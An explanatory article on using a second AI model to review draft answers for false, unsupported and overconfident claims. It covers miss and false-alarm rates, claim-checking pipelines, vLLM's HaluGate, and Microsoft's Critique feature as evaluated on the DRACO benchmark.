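# Second AI models that check answers for factual error and overconfidence before users see them

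## What does a second-model reviewer do, and how is its success measured?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists faults for users, including wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and references, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. It advises users to check anything important against a reliable source.

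Some products do part of that checking before the user sees the answer. One model, the *generator*, writes a draft, and the product passes it to a *reviewer* with instructions to look for errors. The reviewer is either a second model or the same model in a separate call. Microsoft offers this in Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. With Researcher's Critique option, a GPT model from OpenAI drafts the report and a Claude model from Anthropic reviews it before delivery.

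### One question, from draft to delivery

Suppose a traveller in the United States asks an assistant whether a power bank is allowed on a plane and where to pack it. The generator drafts a short reply with the answer "yes" and advice to pack the power bank in the checked suitcase. The reply gives the standard size limit as 100 watt-hours and links to a news release from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. It ends with the sentence "Your airline will let you bring it."

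Before the traveller sees the draft, the product sends it to the reviewer with the question and sometimes reference documents. The reviewer returns a verdict on the whole answer or on each statement in it. A good reviewer would object to all three statements after the "yes". The product can then withhold the draft, attach a warning or have a model rewrite it. After a rewrite, the traveller might read that the power bank belongs in the cabin bag, that the US limit is 100 watt-hours per battery (or up to 160 with the airline's approval), and that some airlines are stricter, so it is worth asking the airline.

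### Three kinds of fault

The advice about the suitcase is a **false statement**. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows power banks only in carry-on baggage, according to its *PackSafe* page.

The size limit is true, but it is an **unsupported statement** because the linked source does not back it up. ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation* announces a limit of two power banks per passenger and a ban on recharging them in flight, but it contains no figure in watt-hours. A *grounding check* compares the sentence with supplied documents, here the linked release, and should flag it. An *open-domain check* should let it pass, because it tests only whether the sentence is true, with no reference document supplied.

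The promise about the airline is an **overconfident statement**, meaning that it expresses more certainty than its chance of being right warrants. The airline may well accept the power bank, but the FAA warns that many carriers set tighter limits on number and size, and the generator has no information about which carrier the traveller is using. A true statement can also be overconfident if the generator had only weak grounds for it.

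People who build tests for reviewers often use the word "hallucination" for both false claims and unsupported ones. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates the two formally. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in the answer.

- By the *faithfulness* standard, an answer is at fault if it contains any claim c that R does not support.
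- By the *factual-correctness* standard, it is at fault only if R contradicts some claim c, or if c is a specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

The two standards agree when the core of an answer is wrong, and when a correct core comes with a false extra detail. They differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference doesn't mention, as with the 100 watt-hours. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then compared those labels with automated ones. For most pairings of judging model and generator, the automated labels matched the human ones better when the prompt asked about factual correctness than when it asked about support from the reference. A reviewer's apparent error rate therefore depends partly on which of these questions its operator asks it.

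A grounding check is also only as reliable as the documents it uses. The FAA page (last updated in April 2026) gives no federal limit on the number of most batteries, while ICAO's rule from March allows two power banks. A draft answer about power banks that reads "there is no limit on how many" would pass a check against the FAA page but fail one against ICAO's rule.

Overconfidence gets less attention in the test sets. The taxonomy in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) puts "overclaims without broad support" in the same class as fabrication, such as a made-up invention called the "chromoflare device". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy tests do not distinguish a confident wrong answer from a suitably hedged one. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, does distinguish them, counting a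 wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination. *Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right, requires separate measures.

One sentence can have all three faults. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had co-written. According to the summary, the study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth caught the error because he knew the paper; he could not have detected it from the summary's tone.

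### Review, rereading, filtering and scoring

Several other practices look like second-model review, and evidence about them does not carry over without care.

Many models check their own work as they write. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Because this checking happens inside the draft, it gives the product no separate verdict to act on, so review needs a separate call. The reviewer may be the same model that wrote the draft, in a new session without the original conversation (*fresh-context review*), or a model from a different line (*cross-family review*).

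Filters for harmful content don't check for factual error or overconfidence. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for Amazon's safety tools, lists filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct separately from its grounding checks. A hate or violence filter would not flag polite but wrong advice to put a power bank in a checked suitcase.

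Quality scoring also uses a second model, but on finished work. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes both review and scoring. Critique's reviewer works on the draft before the user gets the report. Microsoft also had GPT-5.2 grade the completed reports for a benchmark of 100 research tasks, and those grades did not change the reports.

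Users also run their own checks. In a survey by the research firm GWI, 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). Some of them now use a second AI to check the first one's output. These checks happen only after the user has received the answer, and only if the user thinks to run them.

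### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed error* is a statement the reviewer passes even though it is false, overconfident, or lacks support that the operator requires. A *false alarm* is a sound statement that the reviewer flags. Evaluators can also count both mistakes by whole answer, if one bad statement is enough to make an answer bad.

Take 1,000 draft answers, 50 of them bad. The reviewer flags 35 of the 50 and misses 15. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Four rates follow:

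- The *miss rate* is the share of bad answers that get through: 15 of 50, or 30%.
- *Recall* is the share of bad answers that the reviewer flags: 35 of 50, or 70%. It equals one minus the miss rate.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound answers that the reviewer flags: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 35 of 130, or 27%.

Most of the low precision comes from the scarcity of errors rather than from a poor reviewer. With 19 sound answers for every bad one, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. This effect usually doesn't show up in test sets, because their makers include plenty of errors. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the documentation for a grounding check that developers can add to their products, reports results on 300 statements, half of them bad. Its default model, gpt-4.1-mini, reached a precision of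 about 81% at a recall of 80%, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 19%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same on live traffic where 5% of statements were bad, precision would drop to about 18%, and about four in five flags would be false, compared with one in five on the test set.

The term "false positive" also has opposite meanings in different papers. For OpenAI and for Valjakka and colleagues, a "positive" is a hallucination, so a "false positive" is a false alarm. Papers on *verifiers*, models that judge whether a solution is correct, often take "correct" as the positive result. For example, Lu and colleagues' false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Both uses appear in work on checking mathematics. The ten "false positives" in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) are incomplete proofs that the verifier accepted, while those in *Theorist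 Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI in economic theory, are needless objections to sound work.

| What the reviewer does | Plain name | If "positive" means an error | If "positive" means correct | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a bad answer | caught error | true positive | true negative | 35 |
| Passes a bad answer | missed error | false negative | false positive | 15 |
| Flags a sound answer | false alarm | false positive | false negative | 95 |
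| Passes a sound answer | sound answer delivered | true negative | true positive | 855 |

The meaning of precision and recall depends on which answers are labeled positive. Lu and colleagues define precision as the share of *accepted* answers that are correct. In the example, that is 855 of 870, or 98.3%, compared with the 27% above for the same reviewer. A reported precision therefore means little without knowing what counted as positive.

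### The delivered error rate

Users meet only the answers that get through, so the figure that matters most to them is the share of delivered answers that are bad. Let e be the error rate of the drafts, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, and suppose that the product withholds every flagged answer. Bad answers get through at the rate e·m, and sound ones at the rate (1−e)(1−f). Therefore:

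delivered error rate = e·m / (e·m + (1−e)(1−f))

With e = 5%, m = 30% and f = 10%, the error rate among answers that reach the user is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.855), or about 1.7%, which is roughly two thirds lower than without the reviewer. But the reviewer also blocks 13% of all answers, and nearly three quarters of those are correct.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because review multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by m/(1−f). In the example, this is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Review lowers the error rate only if m is smaller than 1−f, which means the reviewer passes bad answers less often than sound ones. A reviewer that flags at random withholds answers without lowering the error rate. Extra false alarms raise the error rate if m stays the same. With f at 30%, delivered errors rise from 1.7% to 2.2%, because fewer sound answers are delivered alongside the same number of bad ones.

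Lu and colleagues use nearly the same quantity. Their *verifier gain* is the verifier's precision, as they define it, minus the generator's unaided accuracy, here 98.3% minus 95%, or 3.3 percentage points. They apply it to a system that keeps drafting until the verifier accepts an answer. For products that rewrite a flagged draft, the calculation must also account for whether the rewrite repairs the error, leaves it in place or adds a new one.

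A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for single statements can also be too high for long reports. Suppose a reviewer checks each statement separately and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If those mistakes are independent, about a third of entirely sound answers with twenty statements will have at least one flag.

### Why shared errors, misses and delay decide the matter

Putting numbers into the formula is easy, but the operator of a live product seldom knows them.

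A reviewer's miss rate depends on which generator it is paired with. If both models learned the same outdated baggage rule, the reviewer will pass the draft that repeats it. *Theorist Toolbox* acknowledges that its own method would not detect a flawed step shared by the proposing and checking models. Suppose the reviewer in the example shares 40% of the generator's errors, passes all of those, and catches 70% of the rest. Its miss rate is then 58% instead of 30%, and delivered errors come to 3.3%, almost double the earlier figure. It is therefore worth knowing how often two models make the same errors before paying for the second.

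Misses are also hard to detect. An operator can find false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but missed errors are mixed in with the other delivered answers, with nothing to mark them. In the example, a random sample of 100 delivered answers would contain fewer than two bad ones on average, far too few to estimate the miss rate reliably.

An *inline check* delays the answer because it has to finish before the user sees anything. In OpenAI's tests of its grounding check, the median time ranged from about 7 seconds with gpt-4.1-mini to 34 seconds with gpt-5. That wait may be acceptable for a long research report, but probably not for a traveller at a check-in desk. Delay can also increase the miss rate if the operator sets a time limit and lets the system *fail open*, which means delivering the answer unchecked when the reviewer times out or returns an unusable result. OpenAI's tool fails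 open when the reviewing model's output is malformed, by recording the answer as not flagged. If 5% of answers in the example skipped the check in this way, the miss rate would rise from 30% to 33.5% with the same reviewer.

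## How does a reviewer check a draft answer?

Most published checkers follow the same steps, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out for long answers. One model splits each sentence into separate claims, a search tool gathers evidence for each claim, another model labels the claim as supported or not, and the system combines the labels into a verdict. Some checkers first decide whether the answer needs a factual check. Some use a third label to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't cover.

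Take the traveller with the power bank again, and suppose the generator writes this draft:

> Yes, and it is handy on a long flight, but it has to go in your cabin bag. In the United States the limit is 100 watt-hours per battery, or up to 200 with the airline's approval. ICAO's rules allow two per passenger.

The error is the figure 200, which should be 160. If the reviewer has the FAA's page and ICAO's news release, a check without mistakes would go like this:

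| Claim | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| On US flights, a power bank has to go in the cabin bag | FAA: carry-on baggage only | Supported |
| In the US, the limit is 100 watt-hours per battery | FAA: 100 watt-hours | Supported |
| In the US, the limit is 200 watt-hours with the airline's approval | FAA: 160 watt-hours with approval | Contradicted |
| ICAO's rules allow two power banks per passenger | ICAO: two per passenger | Supported |

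### Deciding what to check

Checking a poem for factual support wastes time and can cause false alarms. HaluGate, a checker that the open-source project vLLM published in December 2025, therefore starts with a classifier that sorts requests. Factual questions, such as the traveller's, go on to the check, while requests for creative writing, opinions or help with code skip it. But the classifier receives only the request, and answers to other kinds of request can also contain factual claims. If the traveller asked for a packing poem, a line that put the power bank in the suitcase would probably go unchecked.

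Other checkers filter the draft itself. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) drops sentences that contain only opinions, instructions or signposting. This is risky for advice. A filter that went by grammar would treat "Pack it in your checked suitcase" as an instruction and let it through unchecked, even though it rests on a false belief about the rules.

Sentences can also drop out later in the process. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, ElementCheck returned a verdict on 81% of the sentences that contained checkable claims, averaged over three test sets. Rival methods ranged from 44% to 96%. The method with the widest coverage judged poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 54%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 50%.)

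### Splitting the answer into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method developed at Microsoft Research that prompts a language model three times for each sentence. The model first keeps only the checkable content, which would remove "handy on a long flight" from the example. It then resolves ambiguous wording using the user's question and the surrounding text, and finally writes out the claims with any inferred context in square brackets. If the model can't settle an ambiguity, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids judging a claim the generator never made, but any error in the sentence goes unchecked.

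Splitting can also remove context that changes the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it might look false when a search finds that he opposes regulation of healthcare. To test for lost context, they write the fullest possible version of the claim, gather evidence for both versions, and see whether the verdicts differ. In the power bank answer, "the airline can approve up to 200" would be a bad split, because a search could return baggage weights.

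Estimates of how often a splitter produces claims that can't be understood or checked on their own vary widely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that their own splitter had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to screen statements from 14 public test sets. The model rejected about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to check on their own, including "This is not considered overpopulation." The two figures come from different material and different judges, so neither is a general rate, but an operator can't assume that a splitter's claims will stand alone.

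It is also not obvious how finely to split an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into two claims, then smaller ones, until the list includes "California exists". Wang and colleagues avoid splitting sentences where they can. They link the pairs of entities that a sentence connects, and treat the sentence as complex if the links form separate groups or if two entities are more than three links apart. They check complex sentences link by link and give the rest to the model whole.

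On 2,468 sentences that all the compared methods covered, this method distinguished supported sentences from the rest about as well as VeriScore, which extracts separate claims throughout (balanced accuracy of 73.8% against 74.4%). It did better at the harder task of also separating contradicted from unsupported sentences (57% against 52%).

### Finding evidence

The reviewer may already have documents, or it may need to search for them. Either way, it has to check each claim against a passage that addresses it. In the example, the FAA page settles the first three claims and ICAO's release settles the fourth. If the reviewer used only the FAA page, "two per passenger" could look wrong, because that page gives no federal limit on the number of most batteries.

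Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured how much it matters to match each part of a claim with its own evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and had people label each part and mark the sentences in news articles that settled it. Qwen3-14B, a language model, then judged the whole rumours. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.56 without splitting and 0.63 when each part came with the correct label and its own evidence. When each part came with the correct label but the full set of evidence, F1 rose by only 0.02, which could be chance. On another test set, splitting without labels or matched evidence lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

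Even with matched evidence, F1 fell to 0.55 without the correct labels for the parts, slightly below the score for unsplit rumours. A live reviewer has neither human-selected passages nor correct labels, so 0.63 is better treated as an upper limit than as its expected score.

More evidence does not always help, either. Wang and colleagues normally give the model the top ten snippets from a web search. In a test with that setup, GPT-4o-mini caught 16% of the sentences that the evidence did not support. It caught 11% with twenty snippets and 9% with passages from the full text of five pages. They suspect that the extra text distracts the model.

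A second, narrower search on whatever remained unsettled helped far more, raising the share to 52%, although false alarms doubled from about 5.5% to 11%. For the traveller's answer, the reviewer would search for the limit with airline approval instead of the whole second sentence again.

### Judging the claims and combining the results

Whether a claim is "contradicted" or "unsupported" depends partly on the evidence the reviewer has. The FAA page contradicts the figure of 200. If the reviewer had only ICAO's release, which gives no figure in watt-hours, the same claim would be unsupported. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe a checker from the monitoring company Datadog that lets customers flag both kinds of claim or only contradictions. A customer who chose only contradictions would miss the 200 if the checker had only ICAO's release.

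Some claims have no clear label. Seo and colleagues judged 9% of the 1,749 statements that passed their screening to be ambiguous, even with the source document. In over a third of the ambiguous cases, the document gave incomplete or indirect information. Others involved vague wording, outside knowledge or rounding, such as whether "1,000" matches a source that gives 1,000.3.

The system then has to combine several labels into one verdict. Under a strict rule, one contradicted claim fails the whole answer. Under a proportional rule, the example scores 75% because three of its four claims are sound, so a product with a pass mark of 70% would show the user the wrong limit. The strict rule catches this error, but it also rejects a good answer if even one claim is wrongly marked as contradicted.

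*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules as training signals for a model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained with the strict rule averaged 61% across seven tests, against 55% with the other rule. This result concerns training a model to write accurate answers, and a proportional score might still be better for showing users which parts of an answer to doubt.

In Wang and colleagues' method, a complex sentence fails if the evidence contradicts any of its links and passes if the evidence supports all of them. If some links remain unsettled, the checker rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again. If sources conflict and the checker can't resolve the conflict, it returns "not enough information".

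An "unverified" label can limit the damage from a weak reviewer. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with a smaller graph-based model that labelled 35% of the parts of rumours unverified, against Qwen's 16%. The smaller model's labels were much worse overall, yet with matched evidence its final verdicts on whole rumours were almost as good (F1 of 0.58 against 0.60, though its results varied a lot between runs). But it recognised only 4% of the false parts, while Qwen recognised 31%. If a product treats "unverified" as a pass, a reviewer that uses the label often may let more errors through.

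### Four kinds of reviewer

The model that does the judging can be of several kinds, and they differ most in what information they can draw on.

| Reviewer | What it can draw on | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | The source, question and answer, plus patterns from labelled examples | Whether the source is right, or whether a claim is true when there is no source |
| Entailment model | One passage and one claim | Anything outside those two texts |
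| General language model prompted as a judge | Everything in its prompt, plus facts from its training | What changed after its training, or which of its learned "facts" are wrong |
| Reviewer that searches the web | Search results, plus the model's own knowledge | What the search fails to find, or whether a plausible page is right |

Without a supplied document, the first two could not identify 200 as the error. A prompted judge could identify it if it had learned the correct limit, and a reviewer that searches could do so if it found the FAA's page.

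Small classifiers are cheap to run, but they are less reliable when a verdict depends on combining several facts. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck, a trained checker with 7 billion parameters, with general models from early 2025. MiniCheck scored 81 on their cleaned-up test set, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86. It fell well behind the best model on the two sources that required the most complex reasoning. Checking a claim that a 120 watt-hour power bank needs approval is a simple example, because the reviewer has to combine two limits.

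A small reviewer can outperform a much larger one, though. LettuceDetect's makers report that *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, a 2026 model with 2 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.60 at locating errors in coding agents' answers, against 0.22 for a general judge with 550 billion parameters. The large judges flagged too much. The makers ran this test themselves, on the kind of material they had trained the model for, where a small classifier should do best.

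An *entailment model* takes a passage and a claim and classifies the passage as implying the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. These models can make mistakes even on this narrow task. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled whether 80 extracted claims followed from their source sentences. One entailment model's answers differed from those labels in 32 cases in one set-up and 12 in another, while a prompted GPT-4o's differed in five.

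A prompted judge is more flexible, and its behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. Biswas and Vernier ask the model to list every disagreement between the source and the answer, with a quotation from each, and allow it to withdraw an objection after comparing the quotations. Their prompt labels the source "expert advice" and the draft a "candidate answer" to make clear which one counts as true. On RAGTruth, a set of answers with human labels, GPT-4o caught 83% of the unfaithful answers with this prompt and 68% with another company's prompt, but its precision was lower with this prompt, at 79% against 91%. An operator can therefore change the balance of misses and false alarms by changing only the prompt.

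Searching gives a reviewer knowledge that the other reviewers lack, but it takes more work. ElementCheck averaged 21 searches and 26 model calls to check an answer of about 465 words.

### HaluGate from request to warning

HaluGate combines a trained classifier with an entailment model and doesn't use a general language model as a judge. Its evidence is the output of tools the generator has already used, such as a database lookup or document search, and it does no searching of its own. vLLM describes HaluGate as having two stages, while *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a later paper on the software that contains it, divides the same parts into three.

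The request classifier runs first. vLLM trained it on 50,000 examples from 14 datasets, and it sorted 96.4% of its validation examples correctly. If it marks the request as factual and tool results are available, the *token-level detector* receives the tool results, the question and the answer. It labels each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer as supported or hallucinated, and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. By default, it flags a token only if its confidence is above 0.8. If the assistant had looked up the FAA page, the detector should flag "200".

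The entailment model then compares each flagged span with the tool results. HaluGate counts a span as an error if the results contradict it, and as unverifiable if they neither support nor contradict it. If the results support the span, HaluGate drops the flag. The check adds a fraction of a second. The operator can have HaluGate block the answer, insert a warning or attach a label for other software to read.

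This last stage removes false alarms, but it can't catch hallucinations the detector missed, because it receives only the spans the detector flagged. According to vLLM, the detector alone misses nearly half of hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are false. If the detector doesn't flag "200", no later stage of HaluGate checks the figure. Short spans may also be hard for the entailment model to assess, because "200" by itself, like a badly split claim, has lost its unit and subject.

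vLLM also tried a single model that would find errors and classify them at once, but its F1 was only 22%. LettuceDetect, whose earlier work inspired HaluGate's detector, now does both in one pass with an F1 of 69% for locating errors on its own test set. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the separate entailment stage may owe more to the models of 2025 than to the task.

HaluGate can't catch an error when there is no source text, because its detector was trained to flag answer tokens that a given text doesn't support. vLLM's own example is a model that gives Einstein's birth year as 1900 without calling any tool.

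In such cases HaluGate can label the answer as factual but unverified. If the assistant had written the power bank answer from memory, the draft would get that label whether it gave the limit as 200 or 160. If the tool had returned a faulty page with the figure 200, HaluGate would have no basis for flagging that figure in the draft.

### What should the reviewer see?

An operator also has to decide how much of the conversation to give the reviewer. If the reviewer receives only the answer, the user's wording and the generator's arguments can't influence it. But then it has only its own knowledge to check the answer against, and it can't determine what the "Yes" at the start of the example refers to.

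**The user's question** can supply context that a claim in the answer lacks. Claimify uses it to turn "John has called for peace" into a claim about a celebrity and the Middle East. The argument against showing the reviewer the question is that questions can contain false assumptions, which the reviewer may accept just as the generator did. For example, "How many power banks can I put in my suitcase?" assumes that power banks are allowed in the suitcase.

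A reviewer needs **the sources** to check whether they support the answer, and it can quote the passage behind its objection. But relying on them also limits the errors it can catch. Biswas and Vernier's checker assumes the supplied context is true, and a reviewer that sees only the generator's documents may not notice that a better one was missing.

Some designs show the reviewer the sources but hide the draft answer. Li and colleagues argue that a reviewer who sees a fluent draft tends to confirm it. In MARCH, one copy of a model writes the answer, another turns its claims into questions, and a third answers those questions from the documents without seeing the draft. In the example, the question would be how many watt-hours the airline can approve. The third copy would answer 160, and the mismatch with the draft's 200 would reveal the error.

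Training with this method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on two sets of grounding tests from 55% to 75%. The gain comes from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much hiding the draft contributed. The approach also leaves a claim unchecked if no question covers it.

**The generator's reasoning** is the most contested item. It might reveal a wrong step or a guess that is missing from the final answer, but it might also persuade the reviewer that a wrong answer is right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten judge models on the same answers with and without the reasoning. On one set of 500 factual questions, the generator, Qwen3-8B, was right 23% of the time. When Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge, it passed half of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Seeing the reasoning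 reduced the share of wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed from 29% to 8%, but raised the share of correct answers it rejected from 9% to 44%.

The reasoning presented with an answer swayed even the strong judges. All ten passed more answers when the reasoning came from a more capable generator, DeepSeek-V3.1. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers had not changed. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, so a reviewer that can reason before deciding might do better.

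Showing the reviewer the generator's reasoning is safer when the reviewer can test each step against a source. *SAFE* (2026) describes a verifier that does this while the generator is still working. In one case, the question concerned Lake Eden, but a model checking its own work settled on a passage containing the word "Eden" when the evidence was in a different passage. An external check of each step can catch this kind of error before the generator builds an answer on it. For a product without sources to check against, Tu and colleagues' results are a reason to leave the reasoning out unless the operator has tested its own reviewer with and without it.

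## Which products use a second model this way, and what have they reported?

Microsoft and DoorDash, a US delivery company, have each described such a check in detail and published a figure for its effect. Microsoft's system checks long research reports, which users already expect to wait for, while DoorDash's checked replies in a live support chat. Both companies measured their own products, and neither figure shows what share of errors the check missed.

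### Microsoft's Critique

Researcher searches the web and a user's work files, then writes a report with citations. Critique, which Microsoft announced on 30 March 2026, splits that job between two models. A GPT model plans the research, runs the searches and writes a draft. Claude then reviews the draft against a rubric (a fixed list of criteria) and produces the version that the user receives. In the announcement, gauravanand describes three parts of the rubric:

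- **Source reliability:** the report should rely on reputable, verifiable sources that suit the subject.
- **Completeness:** the report should cover everything the user asked for, with relevant insights.
- **Evidence grounding:** every key claim should have a precise citation to a reliable source.

The grounding rule targets unsupported statements, and the rule about sources gives some protection against claims that match an unreliable page. The completeness rule has little to do with error. It also gives Claude, the reviewer, a reason to add material, and the announcement describes no further check on those additions. No rule specifically covers overconfidence. The demand for citations should catch a promise such as "Your airline will let you bring it", but an overstated claim that cites a reputable source could pass.

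According to the announcement, the generator does the searching, and citations improved mainly through better use of sources already found. If Claude works mostly from the pages GPT collected, it has little chance of detecting that a better page is missing.

It is hard to establish when Critique runs, because Microsoft has changed its description. At launch, it ran by default whenever a user left the model menu on "Auto". Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to the administrators who manage Copilot for their organisations, originally gave the same rule. On 29 April, Microsoft changed the notice to say that Critique runs when the user selects "Critique".

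The help pages conflict in the same way. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Critique runs automatically under Auto, but on another page Microsoft tells users to select it from the menu. The amended notice is the most recent of the dated documents, so users probably now have to select Critique themselves, and those who don't may be getting unreviewed reports.

Access is also limited. Critique requires a paid Copilot licence, membership of Microsoft's Frontier early-access programme, and an administrator's permission to use Anthropic's models. Until January 2026, administrators had to opt in to those models under Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft then brought the models under its own terms and switched them on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries, and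 did not offer them in its government clouds. By August, Microsoft had moved Critique's planned general release from July to December 2026, and the feature was still "in development" (Microsoft, 2026).

The same menu offers Model Council, which also uses GPT and Claude, but neither model reviews the other's draft. Each researches the question and writes a full report, and a judge model adds a cover letter describing where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Microsoft leaves the user to choose one report or combine them. If one report gave the power bank limit as 200 watt-hours and the other as 160, the cover letter should point out the conflict, but the user would still have to find out which was right. If both incorrectly gave 200, the cover letter would list the limit as a point of agreement.

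### What the DRACO test measured

Microsoft tested Critique on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and in academia. Its 100 tasks cover ten domains, including medicine, law and finance. The researchers took real requests to Perplexity's research tool whose answers had left users dissatisfied, removed personal details, and made the requests more specific and demanding.

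Domain experts, with help from a language model, then wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault such as dangerous medical advice. A judging model marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the score is:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

A report that earns 60 of 100 possible points but contains a fault weighted −10 scores 50%. Negative totals count as zero.

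Researcher with Critique scored 3.33 points higher than single-model Researcher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved, and Microsoft reports that all four gains were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The gain was significant in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic tasks (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" tasks (p = 0.16), where scores varied widely. The domains averaged only ten tasks each, so these results don't show that Critique fails in those two.

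DRACO's factual accuracy score mainly measures whether a report contains the expected facts, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements. An average task has 20.5 accuracy criteria, of which 20.1 give credit for a correct fact the report should contain and only 0.4 penalise a fault. If a criterion requires the 160 watt-hour limit, a report that gives 200 usually loses the same number of points as one that gives no upper limit. A false statement about something outside the criteria may not lower the score at all.

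Critique could therefore have raised the accuracy score by filling gaps, without removing any errors. The gain is also small in absolute terms. If all the accuracy criteria had equal weight, 2.58 points would mean about one more expected fact in every two reports. Microsoft attributes the gain to Critique challenging weak claims. That may well be true, but testing it would require counting the false statements in each draft and in the finished report.

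### How much of the gain comes from the second model?

Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* (2026) gives more prominence to a different comparison, reporting that Researcher with Critique beat every other research system tested on DRACO. It scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, higher than the best of them, Perplexity's tool running Claude Opus 4.6.

Critique can explain only part of that lead. Adding it raised none of the four component scores by more than 3.33 points, so it probably didn't raise the total by much more. Without Critique, Researcher would probably still have beaten Perplexity by more than three points.

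The way DRACO was built may also have lowered Perplexity's score. Its tasks began as requests that had gone badly for Perplexity, and a task's criteria were sent back for revision whenever Perplexity's tool scored above 90%. The Decoder pointed out that Microsoft's comparison left out OpenAI's newer research tool, which runs on GPT-5.

The comparison with single-model Researcher is more informative, but Critique adds both a different model and another pass over the report. Microsoft did not match the amount of computation, and the announcement includes no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft against the same rubric. The gain could therefore come from Claude's different strengths or from the extra work on each report.

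Other DRACO results show how much the process around a model can affect its score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8 with search and code tools, and 70.5 inside Perplexity's research system.

The choice of judge is another complication. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 and described it as the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper. But a strict judge is not necessarily an accurate one. DRACO's makers chose Gemini 3 Pro as their main judge after a study of how well models' grades matched people's. The three judges gave these scores to the same reports:

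| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| OpenAI's research tool (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

All three judges ranked Perplexity first. They disagreed about the other two systems, and Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model, scored another Claude model nine points above OpenAI's tool. This may be because judges favour writing from their own model family. In Microsoft's test, that bias would probably have worked against Critique, because Claude produced the final text and a GPT model graded it. Results from a second judge would have made the finding more convincing.

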